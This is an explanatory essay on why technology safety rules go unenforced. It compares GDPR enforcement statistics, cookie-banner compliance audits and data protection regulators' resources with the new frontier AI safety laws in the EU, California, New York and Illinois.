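# Why technology safety rules go unenforced, and how to make AI safety rules enforceable

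## What enforcing a safety rule involves

Regulatory enforcement is the work public authorities do to make companies obey the law. They look for breaches, investigate them, decide whether the company is at fault, and impose a penalty or order a remedy. Over the past decade, legislatures have written demanding duties for technology companies, first on personal data and then on artificial intelligence (AI). The newest duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The protection these duties give depends heavily on whether companies face consequences for breaking them, and often they do not.

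### From a written duty to changed conduct

A statutory duty changes what a company does only through a sequence of breach, detection, investigation, decision, sanction and payment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, illustrates this sequence. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them.

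Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before staff use it widely inside the company. The statute makes that promise a legal duty. The company is in a hurry and skips the test, which is the breach. Outsiders would not see this, so detection probably depends on an employee telling the state's Attorney General. Investigation means obtaining the test records and working out what the company did. The Attorney General's lawyers then decide that it broke the law. They cannot fine the company themselves, so they have to sue, and the court may impose at most $1 million per violation. The company may appeal, and pay years later or not at all. Even if it pays, it may skip the test on its next model.

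Cases drop out at every step. Imagine 1,000 breaches and an authority that does fairly well: it detects 70% of them, investigates 70% of those it detects, and keeps up the same rate through decision, sanction and payment. The share of breaches that end in a paid penalty is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 168 of the 1,000. If 70% of the companies that pay also mend their ways, 118 breaches have led to changed conduct by this route. The multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent of each other, since each figure is a share of the cases that survived the step before.

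These numbers are invented, and real links are unlikely to be equally strong. Detection may well be the weakest, at least where the company holds the evidence. If detection drops to 20% and the other four links stay at 70%, only 48 breaches in 1,000 end in a paid penalty. Perfecting detection alone would raise that to 240, compared with 200 if all four later links were perfected instead. A higher maximum fine would leave the count at 48 unless it also changed how the authority or the companies behaved, so reformers first need to find out which link loses the most cases.

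The chain is too strict in one respect, because a company may change its conduct before the later steps happen. It may correct a fault after a single letter from the regulator, without a decision or a fine, and a count of penalties would not include that success.

### Enforcement gaps, coverage gaps and compliance

The enforcement gap consists of the breaches of a law that have no consequence for the company. Consequences include fines, warnings and orders to put something right. A coverage gap, by contrast, consists of harmful conduct that the law's wording does not cover, so there is no breach to enforce against.

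Safety rules may not fully cover AI models that companies use only internally. These models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and wider access to the company's code and computers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European and American rules treat them. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025, enforcement would apply only once a developer released a system to outsiders, however dangerous the system was before that. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exemption is narrow as written, but it is hard to tell where it stops applying when a company's main internal use of AI is to do AI research.

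SB 53 does cover internal use. A developer's framework must address the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but, as Kwon and Casper point out, the statute doesn't define that word. This makes the two gaps hard to tell apart. If a few hundred engineers use an unassessed model every day and the company calls this limited use, an observer cannot tell whether the company has gone unpunished for a breach or has committed none, and a court would have to decide.

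Coverage gaps and enforcement gaps need different remedies. To close a coverage gap, the legislature has to change the law's wording, because hiring more investigators cannot close it. Adding strict duties to a law nobody enforces will mostly widen the enforcement gap.

Enforcement by an authority also differs from compliance by a company, and either can exist without much of the other. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Those companies had little to change to meet the bare duty to publish. Conversely, a company can be fined repeatedly and treat the fines as a running cost. A year without fines could therefore mean that every company obeyed or that the regulator failed to detect violations.

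### The laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, and firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Organisations must be able to show that they comply, must assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it, and must normally report a data breach within 72 hours. Each member state has a data protection authority, an independent public body that investigates complaints and can order changes or impose fines. If a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

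The EU AI Act's rules on frontier developers are one part of a much broader law. They cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

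These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to investigate or fine until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Even so, most of the relevant providers signed a code of practice and were putting it into effect, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This account comes from the Commission, which supervises these providers, and signing a code is easier than following it.

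The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Its fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office intends to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these are not enough.

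US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides the framework, these large developers must publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of a model counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

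The law is a cut-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions missing from the new law, including yearly independent audits, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation.

New York has since adopted some of that. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which reached its final form in March 2026, shares California's thresholds and most of its duties but sets the 72-hour limit. Under the act, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register large developers, charge them for the cost of supervision and write detailed rules.

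The third state is Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act revives the audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require a yearly audit of large AI developers by a third party, meaning a body that is neither the company nor the regulator.

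In December 2026 only the European rules and SB 53 are in operation.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties of the largest developers | Enforcer | Maximum fine or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Document models; assess and reduce systemic risks | AI Office of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
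| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus registration; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General, through the courts; a new state office supervises | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
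| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly third-party audit | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The text of SB 53 also leaves an enforcement gap. Smaller frontier developers must publish model reports and report incidents too, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, as the privacy lawyer Haley Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under that clause. New York's main penalty clause has the same limit.

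### Two theories of why companies comply

The economist Gary Becker put deterrence theory into its modern form in 1968. The theory predicts that a company will comply with a rule when the penalty for a breach, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than the gain from the breach.

Responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992, is based on the observation that companies break rules for different reasons, some of them innocent. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up a pyramid of harsher measures only if the company does not cooperate, and eases off once it does.

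The AI Office's plan to talk first and use its formal powers later follows the second pattern, at least in outline.

### Why compare AI with data protection?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the AI Office has had its powers for four months, so neither has much of an enforcement record yet. The GDPR has a record of more than eight years, built under conditions that are similar in several ways. Its largest cases concern global technology firms, some of which also develop frontier models. The evidence is technical, and the company holds it. Both the GDPR and the AI rules also rely on self-assessment. Companies judge how risky their data processing is, and frontier developers define the thresholds at which they will treat a model as dangerous. The authority then has to check those judgements, largely from documents the company wrote.

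A typical data protection breach does a little damage to many people, for example through unwanted tracking or a leaked address. Some of them notice and complain, which helps the authority detect breaches. The American AI statutes are aimed at events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Most breaches of a safety duty will cause no such event. A skipped test usually has no victim, so nobody complains, and in the rare case where disaster follows, a fine afterwards repairs very little. Enforcement against frontier developers therefore has to work before any harm occurs. Kwon and Casper contrast AI regulation with that of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. An AI regulator cannot reliably find out for itself which internal systems a developer is running.

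The frontier laws also bind only a handful of organisations, while the GDPR binds millions. GDPR authorities can look closely at only a small fraction of those, but a competent office with the necessary access and staff could examine every large AI developer every year, so the 20% detection rate in the example above may be too low for AI. However, each of these companies can afford a long legal fight, and one contested case could occupy a small office for years. Percentages also mean little with so few firms, since a case against one of five developers already covers 20% of them.

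The GDPR's record is thus a better guide to the later stages of enforcement, where an authority has to investigate a rich technology company, reach a decision, defend it on appeal and collect the fine. Factory and workplace inspections are probably a closer comparison for discovering a breach before it hurts anyone.

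## Measuring how far data protection law is enforced

Nobody has a complete list of GDPR breaches, so researchers can only estimate the size of the enforcement gap. One way is to use the counts of complaints, decisions and fines that authorities publish to work out roughly how many cases get past each stage. Researchers have also directly tested thousands of websites against one rule, that a site needs consent before it tracks a visitor. The tests are better evidence because the official counts depend heavily on who complains and how each authority sorts its cases.

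### From complaint to fine

The campaign group noyb, which brings complaints against large companies, estimates in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that an average of 1.3% of the cases before EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with Ireland at 0.26%. A case here is either a complaint or an investigation that the authority opened on its own initiative. Some complaints are mistaken or have little to do with data protection, so they would never lead to a fine, and most breaches probably never reach an authority. The share of breaches that lead to a fine could therefore be very different from 1.3%.

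To show how low these rates are, noyb points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines. The comparison is weak because a speed camera records the offence itself, while a complaint is an allegation that somebody still has to investigate. noyb argues more convincingly that some breaches, such as an unanswered request for a copy of one's data, are easy to prove and that authorities could handle them in a standard way.

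The figures below are for 2025 and cover two contrasting authorities, Ireland's and Spain's. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them under the one-stop-shop. Spain's authority, the AEPD, deals mostly with domestic complaints and imposes many smaller fines. The Irish counts come from the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Spanish complaint figures from a summary by the AEPD, and the fines from *Clarity in action* (2026), the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together.

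| 2025 | Ireland | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| All new matters | 16,160, including requests for advice | 32,063 |
| Complaints | 3,385 accepted for handling | 30,931 lodged |
| Fines | 4 | 324 |
| Fines per 1,000 complaints | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Total amount | €530.8 million | €45.2 million |
| Average fine | €132.7 million | about €140,000 |

Spain imposed almost nine times as many fines per complaint as Ireland. The real difference is probably larger, because the Irish count includes only matters the DPC had accepted as genuine complaints, while the Spanish count includes everything people lodged.

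The DPC publishes enough data to follow its cases further. Of the 16,160 matters it received, 21% went on to complaint handling. It closed 2,569 complaints during the year, about three for every four it took on. It issued only ten final decisions, equal to 0.4% of the complaints it closed. Eight of the ten found an infringement and four carried a fine, so a case that reaches a final decision has a fair chance of ending in a penalty.

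Even the figure of 1.2 fines per 1,000 complaints overstates the connection between complaints and fines. Two of the four Irish fines, on the City of Dublin Education and Training Board and the University of Limerick, followed data breaches that the organisations had reported themselves. A count of fines also leaves out the DPC's milder measures. The DPC can now issue a reprimand, a formal public finding of non-compliance, while handling a complaint. Vodafone received one after it failed for two years to act on a request about a stranger's email address that it had wrongly added to a customer's account. That reprimand counts as a consequence under the definition of the enforcement gap used so far.

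### Complaints that end in a settlement

Most cross-border complaints in Ireland end without any finding about whether the company broke the law. The DPC concluded 208 of them in 2025. It reported that 163 (78%) were resolved amicably, which usually means the complainant accepted what the company offered. Only six ended in decisions, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). Going by the DPC's list of final decisions, two of these six cleared the company, four brought a reprimand, in one case with an order to comply, and none brought a fine.

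The Irish Council for Civil Liberties earlier found that 83% of cross-border complaints to the DPC ended in amicable resolution, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*.

The statistics count all settlements together, but whether a settlement is successful enforcement depends on the complaint. If a shop forgot to answer one customer's request and then answers it, little is left to enforce, and the DPC reasonably considers settlement often the best outcome for the individual. If a platform's software ignores every such request, settling with the one person who complained does not help the others. For this reason, EDPB guidelines advise against amicable resolution for repeated offences or cases that affect many people.

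### How the rates mislead

The ratio of fines to complaints can fall even when an authority imposes more fines. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, imposed 378 fines in 2022 and received 15,128 complaints, a ratio of 2.5%. The consultancy BDO, working from the AEPD's annual report, counts 281 fines and 18,855 complaints for 2024, or 1.5%. In 2025 the AEPD imposed 325 fines by BDO's count, 16% more than in 2024, but complaints rose by 64% and the ratio fell to 1.05%.

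Part of this jump may be unrelated to how companies behave. The DPC, which saw a 45% rise in new cases, notes that many complainants now use AI tools to write their complaints, which are often inaccurate or invalid as a result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. Most were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). As complaints become easier to file, their number grows, and every authority looks more lenient when enforcement is measured as a share of complaints.

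Trust also distorts the numbers, because people are more likely to complain if they have heard of the authority and expect it to act. France's authority received 20,150 complaints in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* (2026). That is about 29 for every 100,000 residents, compared with about 63 in Spain. It is equally possible that Spanish companies break the law more often or that Spaniards have more faith in complaining. An authority that earns a good reputation could attract so many complaints that its fine rate falls.

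Companies' own reports are also hard to interpret. Organisations notified the DPC of 16% fewer data breaches in 2025 than in 2024. The DPC says that security may have improved, or that organisations may have decided more of their breaches were too minor to report. It has begun checking the internal breach records that the GDPR requires companies to keep, which should help distinguish between these explanations.

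Timing also distorts decision rates. Cases often last for years, so the decisions made in 2025 mostly concern complaints from earlier years. Across Europe, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and took 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop, which gives a meaningless decision rate of 138%. The Irish and Spanish rates above have the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the 2,569 complaints that the DPC closed, 1,691 had arrived before the year began. A sound rate would follow all the complaints from one year until each had ended. The EDPB has started a project to make the authorities' statistics uniform, and tracking complaints by year of arrival would be a useful addition to it.

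### How a few cases dominate the totals

Newspapers and law firms tend to report the total amount of fines, which is probably the least informative number. The national figures in the EDPB's report add up to 2,161 fines in 30 countries in 2025, worth €1.161 billion. Ireland and France imposed only 88 of them, but those accounted for 88% of the money. A single fine of €530 million, on TikTok for sending European users' data to China, made up 46% of the total. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, a quarter of the number in Europe, but they came to less than €470,000, or about €865 each. If the TikTok decision had slipped into 2026, Europe's total for 2025 would have been nearly halved without any change in how authorities treated other companies.

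Even the official figures are slightly unreliable. The text of the same EDPB report gives the total as €1.146 billion, about €15 million less than the sum of its own table. The EDPB's figure for Spain is €45.2 million, but ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash* (2026), citing the AEPD's annual report, gives more than €48 million.

Public databases miss far more. The law firm CMS runs the best-known list of GDPR fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) describes 440 additions in the year to March 2026, about a fifth of the number that authorities reported to the EDPB for 2025. CMS acknowledges that the true number of cases is probably much higher. One cause is that some authorities treat their fines as confidential, as DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) explains. Small fines on little-known firms are presumably the most likely to be missing, so an average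 calculated from a public list will be too high.

Courts can also overturn fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and sent the case back to the data protection authority. That fine was larger than the €488 million added to CMS's running total over the year. Other fines remain in force but go unpaid for years.

### Testing websites directly

Audits of consent banners avoid most of these problems, because the researchers choose the sample and apply the same test to every site. EU law requires websites to get consent before placing non-essential cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a visitor's browser. The GDPR defines valid consent as a free and unambiguous choice.

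In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banners of 680 websites that were among the 10,000 most popular in the UK and used one of the five leading banner suppliers. They set three minimum conditions: the visitor had to consent by a deliberate act such as a click, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three, and half had no button for refusing everything.

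The same team then tested banner designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points, so websites gain more data by breaking this condition.

One objection to the 11.8% figure is that it depends on the researchers' own reading of the law. The GDPR does not explicitly require banners to have an equally prominent refusal button, and in 2020 a website could still argue that it didn't need one. Some of what Nouwens and colleagues counted as breaches might therefore have been gaps in the law's coverage.

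In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos looked for faults that are harder to defend. They searched 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 whose banners used a common advertising-industry standard, under which the banner stores the visitor's choice as a code that advertisers read. They then compared the code with what the visitor had done. On 141 sites the banner recorded consent before the visitor had made any choice, and on 27 it did so after the visitor had refused. Of the 560 sites they tested in more detail, 54% had at least one suspected violation, most often a pre-selected option.

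Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024). Their software visited 97,000 websites popular in the EU, navigated their cookie banners, refused consent where it could, and checked which cookies the sites had placed. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably kept collecting data after a refusal.

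The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that websites have become far worse since 2020, when only 27 sites turned a refusal into consent. Matte and her colleagues checked what the banner recorded. Bouhoula and colleagues checked what the website did, and a site can record a refusal correctly and place the cookies anyway. Bouhoula's method also relies on software to guess the purpose of each cookie, and it will sometimes guess wrongly. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to bring 65% down to a level anybody would call compliance.

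These results suggest a very large enforcement gap, at least for this rule. About 600 of the 680 British sites failed the 2020 test, while all the authorities in Europe together impose about 2,000 fines a year across all types of GDPR breach and organisation.

Banner audits cover only the part of the law that outsiders can see. A crawler cannot find out whether a company deletes old records or restricts which employees can open a medical file. Authorities sometimes ask about such practices. In 2025, 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle requests to erase data, and 764 organisations answered. But organisations have reason to describe their procedures favourably to their own regulator, so these surveys are a poor substitute for testing those procedures.

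### Changing conduct without many fines

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that fines are the wrong thing to count, because many companies may have changed their practices before any authority contacted them. Several studies comparing companies' practices before and after May 2018 give this view some support.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They counted the outside technology firms, such as advertising and analytics companies, that each site connected to. The number fell by about 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Websites may have concluded that they would not be punished, or they may have installed consent banners and resumed what they now believed to be lawful. The count is consistent with both explanations, though the banner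 audits make it hard to believe that most of the new consent was valid.

Other effects lasted longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR began, the European firms were storing 26% less data than expected from the comparison. Authorities had fined hardly any of them. Storing less data reduces what can leak or be misused, but it doesn't prove that a firm is obeying the law, since even a small amount of data can be kept unlawfully.

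Authorities can also get companies to change their practices without fining them. In November 2023 the British regulator, which enforces a domestic version of the GDPR, wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites and threatened action over their cookie banners. By the end of January 2024, 38 of them had changed their banners to comply. In 2025 the DPC persuaded a company that was selling precise location data from Irish phones to suspend the practice voluntarily. Statistics on fines would not include either case. However, both regulators had powers that these companies could not safely ignore.

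Fines on other firms may have a similar effect. In a survey of data protection professionals by noyb, 61.5% said a fine on another organisation would influence compliance at their own. These are predictions, and noyb campaigns for more fines, but if they are even roughly right, one fine can change the conduct of many companies.

The most relevant evidence for AI comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The researchers count 68 such instances across the two markets and attribute 56 mainly to regulation. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially doubt about training models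 on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

So the GDPR held back some of the richest companies in the world, even though many breaches of it go unpunished. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are still very similar on paper. The researchers think this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, the prospect of enforcement affected what companies did, but so did uncertainty about the rules, which is an inefficient way to make companies cautious.

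This evidence has limits. The researchers inferred the causes from public sources and call their attributions tentative, and a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame a regulator. A delay also shows only that the company hesitated. It could have used the time to fix a privacy problem, or it could have waited for legal advice and then released the same model. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays had also become rarer, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

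### What to count for frontier developers

The public would learn very little about frontier developers from the usual annual totals, because there are too few developers for a meaningful fine rate and their breaches will seldom prompt complaints. An AI regulator could instead publish a complete record, which is impossible under the GDPR. The record would list every duty of every large developer, whether anyone checked it that year, what they found, and what happened next. The entries marked "not checked" would be the most useful, because they don't appear in a count of fines.

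Such a record would have to include duties that outsiders cannot observe. Anyone can confirm that a developer published its safety framework and issued a report with each new model, so researchers will probably audit those documents first, as they did with consent banners. They would need access to the developer's internal records to find out whether it ran the tests described in the documents and acted on the results.

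## Finding out why an authority does not act

When an authority seldom punishes anyone, its critics and its own staff tend to blame the budget. They are often right, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The authority may prefer to advise companies rather than penalize them. Its lawyers may doubt that a court would accept their reading of the law. Or the companies may have so much more knowledge and money than the authority that it cannot build a case. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same authority, and a reform that fixes one problem may not fix another.

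### What each explanation predicts

The simple budget explanation predicts that authorities with more money and staff produce more decisions. A stronger version adds that the GDPR requires authorities to handle every complaint, so only the remaining staff can work on investigations that the authorities start themselves. Suppose an authority has 100 staff and complaints occupy 90 of them. If complaints rise by 10%, they occupy 99, which leaves one person for investigations. If the government then adds five posts, six people can investigate, 40% fewer than the original ten, even though the budget has grown. A weak relation between budget and output therefore wouldn't refute this version. It predicts that investigations shrink when complaints grow faster than staff, and that cases needing technical experts are affected most.

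An authority that supervises millions of organisations may prefer guidance because it reasonably believes that clear advice and a phone call fix more problems than a three-year case against one company. If this preference explains the lack of enforcement, we would expect equally funded authorities to behave differently, sanctions that cost little to impose to go unused, and an authority that receives more money to spend much of it on advice.

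If judges reject an authority's reading of an unclear provision, the authority loses the fine and may also have to drop every similar case. An authority held back by this risk will probably enforce the settled duties and avoid the disputed ones, then become more active once a court or an official guideline has settled the question.

If companies' advantages over the authority are the obstacle, we would expect investigations to stall while the authority waits for documents. We would also expect it to have more success against breaches that outsiders can see than against hidden ones, and against small firms than large ones. Powers to enter premises and inspect systems would probably help more than a general increase in budget.

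### What regulators say about their resources

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked regulators this question. For its report *GDPR in practice* (2024), researchers interviewed 70 people from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, they spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions.

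An overwhelming majority of interviewees said their authority lacked the money, staff or technology to do everything the GDPR requires. Those from only six countries thought their authority had enough staff. Many interviewees described the problem in the example above, where complaints take priority and the authority's own investigations have to wait. "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest," one of them said. At least eight authorities tended to lose technical specialists to private companies after training them. In two countries, travel costs confined investigations to the capital.

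FRA did not check these statements, and officials have reason to favour this explanation, because almost any public body would like a larger budget and few regulators would tell an interviewer that they dislike fining companies. Budgets had also grown. The European Commission's 2020 review of the GDPR reported that the authorities' staff had grown by 42% overall and their funding by 49%. Yet even interviewees whose authorities had received large increases said they could not keep up. This fits the stronger budget explanation, because complaints had risen too.

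Two details in the interviews suggest that choices also matter. At two authorities, the legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers considered the same budget sufficient. The Danish authority reorganised its procedures and cut the time it took to handle a case from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. It used the freed capacity for more advice and public information, which may have been sensible but would have disappointed a government that expected more sanctions.

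### Comparing authorities with each other

Interviews cannot establish whether better-resourced authorities do more. Sivan-Sevilla's *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* tests this with a survey of 18 authorities, 17 of them national and one from the German city-state of Hamburg. Four yes-or-no questions measured how widely each authority looked for breaches, for example whether it started investigations without a complaint. Another four measured how readily it punished them, for example whether it gave companies a second chance before a fine. For 15 of the authorities, Sivan-Sevilla compared the strategy they described in the survey with what they did in 2019 and 2020.

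About half of the 18 described a strategy that was fairly tough on both counts, but their conduct was milder. Nine of the 15 investigated a third or less of the complaints they received, and 11 used fines in fewer than half the cases where they took enforcement measures.

Staffing explained little of the variation in the share of complaints that authorities investigated. The correlation between staff per complaint and investigations per complaint was 0.168, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Both ratios divide by the number of complaints, which tends to raise the correlation, so the real link may be weaker still. But with only 15 authorities, the conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so staffing could have a fairly strong effect or none. The Dutch and Romanian authorities, whose staff carried two to three times the load of the others, investigated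 a low share of complaints, so extreme overload probably does hold an authority back.

Resources and output are only loosely related, as five of the authorities show. In the last column, "low" means 23% or less and "high" means roughly half or more.

| Authority, 2019–20 | Own view of its resources | Technical experts | Investigations relative to complaints | Fines as a share of enforcement measures |
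|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Sufficient | Many | High | Low |
| Poland | Sufficient | Many | Middling | Low |
| Netherlands | Insufficient | Few | Low | Low |
| Slovakia | Insufficient | Few | High | High |
| Bulgaria | Insufficient | Fairly many | 74% | 77% |

The Dutch and Slovak authorities both said they had too little money, and both had few experts, but the Slovak authority investigated and fined far more readily. The French and Polish authorities considered themselves well resourced but seldom issued fines. The preference explanation predicts differences like these.

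Five cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that an authority short of money cannot investigate or fine, but they cannot show how many more cases the Dutch authority would have pursued with twice the staff, because the five countries also differ in their courts, companies and complaints. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow the same authorities for years as their budgets changed. They would also have to weight decisions by effort, since one case against a global platform can take as much work as the hundreds of small fines that an authority like Slovakia's imposes. Even basic counts may not be comparable. The law firm activeMind.legal found that German authorities recorded 27,652 data breach notifications in 2020 and the French authority 12, a difference it attributes to how the authorities collect them.

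Bulgaria's authority described a mild strategy but punished companies more often than any other in the sample. Sivan-Sevilla suspects the reason is that its budget depends partly on the fines it collects. A note in the same paper lists Hamburg and Slovakia as having similar arrangements, and their authorities were the only others that both investigated and fined at high rates. But the main analysis treats Slovakia's budget as unconnected to fines, so the evidence for this explanation comes from only two or three authorities, one of them classified inconsistently. If the explanation is right, an authority's motive to fine may matter more than the size of its budget.

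### A regulator that said it had enough

A lack of money does not easily explain inaction by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which told the European Data Protection Board in 2019 that it had sufficient resources. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, Cambridge law professor David Erdos (2025) reports that the ICO carried out 43 investigations under the UK's version of the GDPR in the year to March 2025, compared with 285 the year before. It issued no enforcement notices, which are its main means of ordering a company to comply. Reprimands, which have no direct legal effect, also became rarer. The German and Spanish authorities take many hundreds of formal actions a year.

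Erdos regards this as a failure to carry out a legal duty. The GDPR calls for fines that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and under its preamble, penalties should follow any infringement that is not minor. On this reading, an authority may choose how to punish a serious breach but has little freedom to leave it unpunished.

Funding alone is unlikely to explain an 85% fall in investigations within a year. Some of the fall may come from a change in what the ICO counts. Erdos (2024), in *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action*, had already called the previous year's figures inconsistent. But a change in counting would not explain the absence of enforcement notices.

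The *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, attributes the ICO's culture of caution to court defeats, too much attention to "assurance" work with organisations, and the difficulty of understanding new technology. It also cites outside pressure, including the ICO's ambiguous legal duty to consider economic growth. The court defeats may therefore partly explain the ICO's preference for guidance.

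The ICO's record under different laws gives a cleaner test, because the authority stays the same. Besides the GDPR, the ICO enforces separate rules on electronic marketing, including unwanted calls and messages. By early 2023, more than 90% of its fines had been for breaches of those rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *ICO enforcement*. In 2021 it fined 33 organisations a total of £3.27 million under them, an average of about £99,000 each. The ICO was evidently willing to issue fines. A plausible reason for the difference is that an unlawful marketing call is easy to prove and the caller is often a small firm, whereas a GDPR case may require the ICO to examine a large company's internal systems and argue about broad principles.

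That reason does not excuse the long neglect of consent banners, which anyone can inspect. The ICO's warning letters to major websites cost little and mostly worked, but it did not send them until more than five years after the GDPR took effect. The law on refusal buttons was less settled in the early years, but neither cost nor hidden evidence can explain much of the delay. The most likely explanation is that the ICO gave other work priority.

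### When the law itself is unclear

Generative AI is the strongest example of legal uncertainty, because legislators wrote the GDPR before such systems existed. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) argues that three of the GDPR's central requirements are difficult or even impossible to apply to generative AI.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent. A developer that copies text from the web cannot realistically ask millions of people for consent, so it has to rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that this is possible. The developer must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the individual case, so neither the company nor an authority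 can be sure in advance.

Personal data must also be accurate, but language models sometimes invent facts about real people. When a public figure complained that ChatGPT got his date of birth wrong, OpenAI replied that it could prevent this only by blocking all personal information about him, which would restrict the public's access to information.

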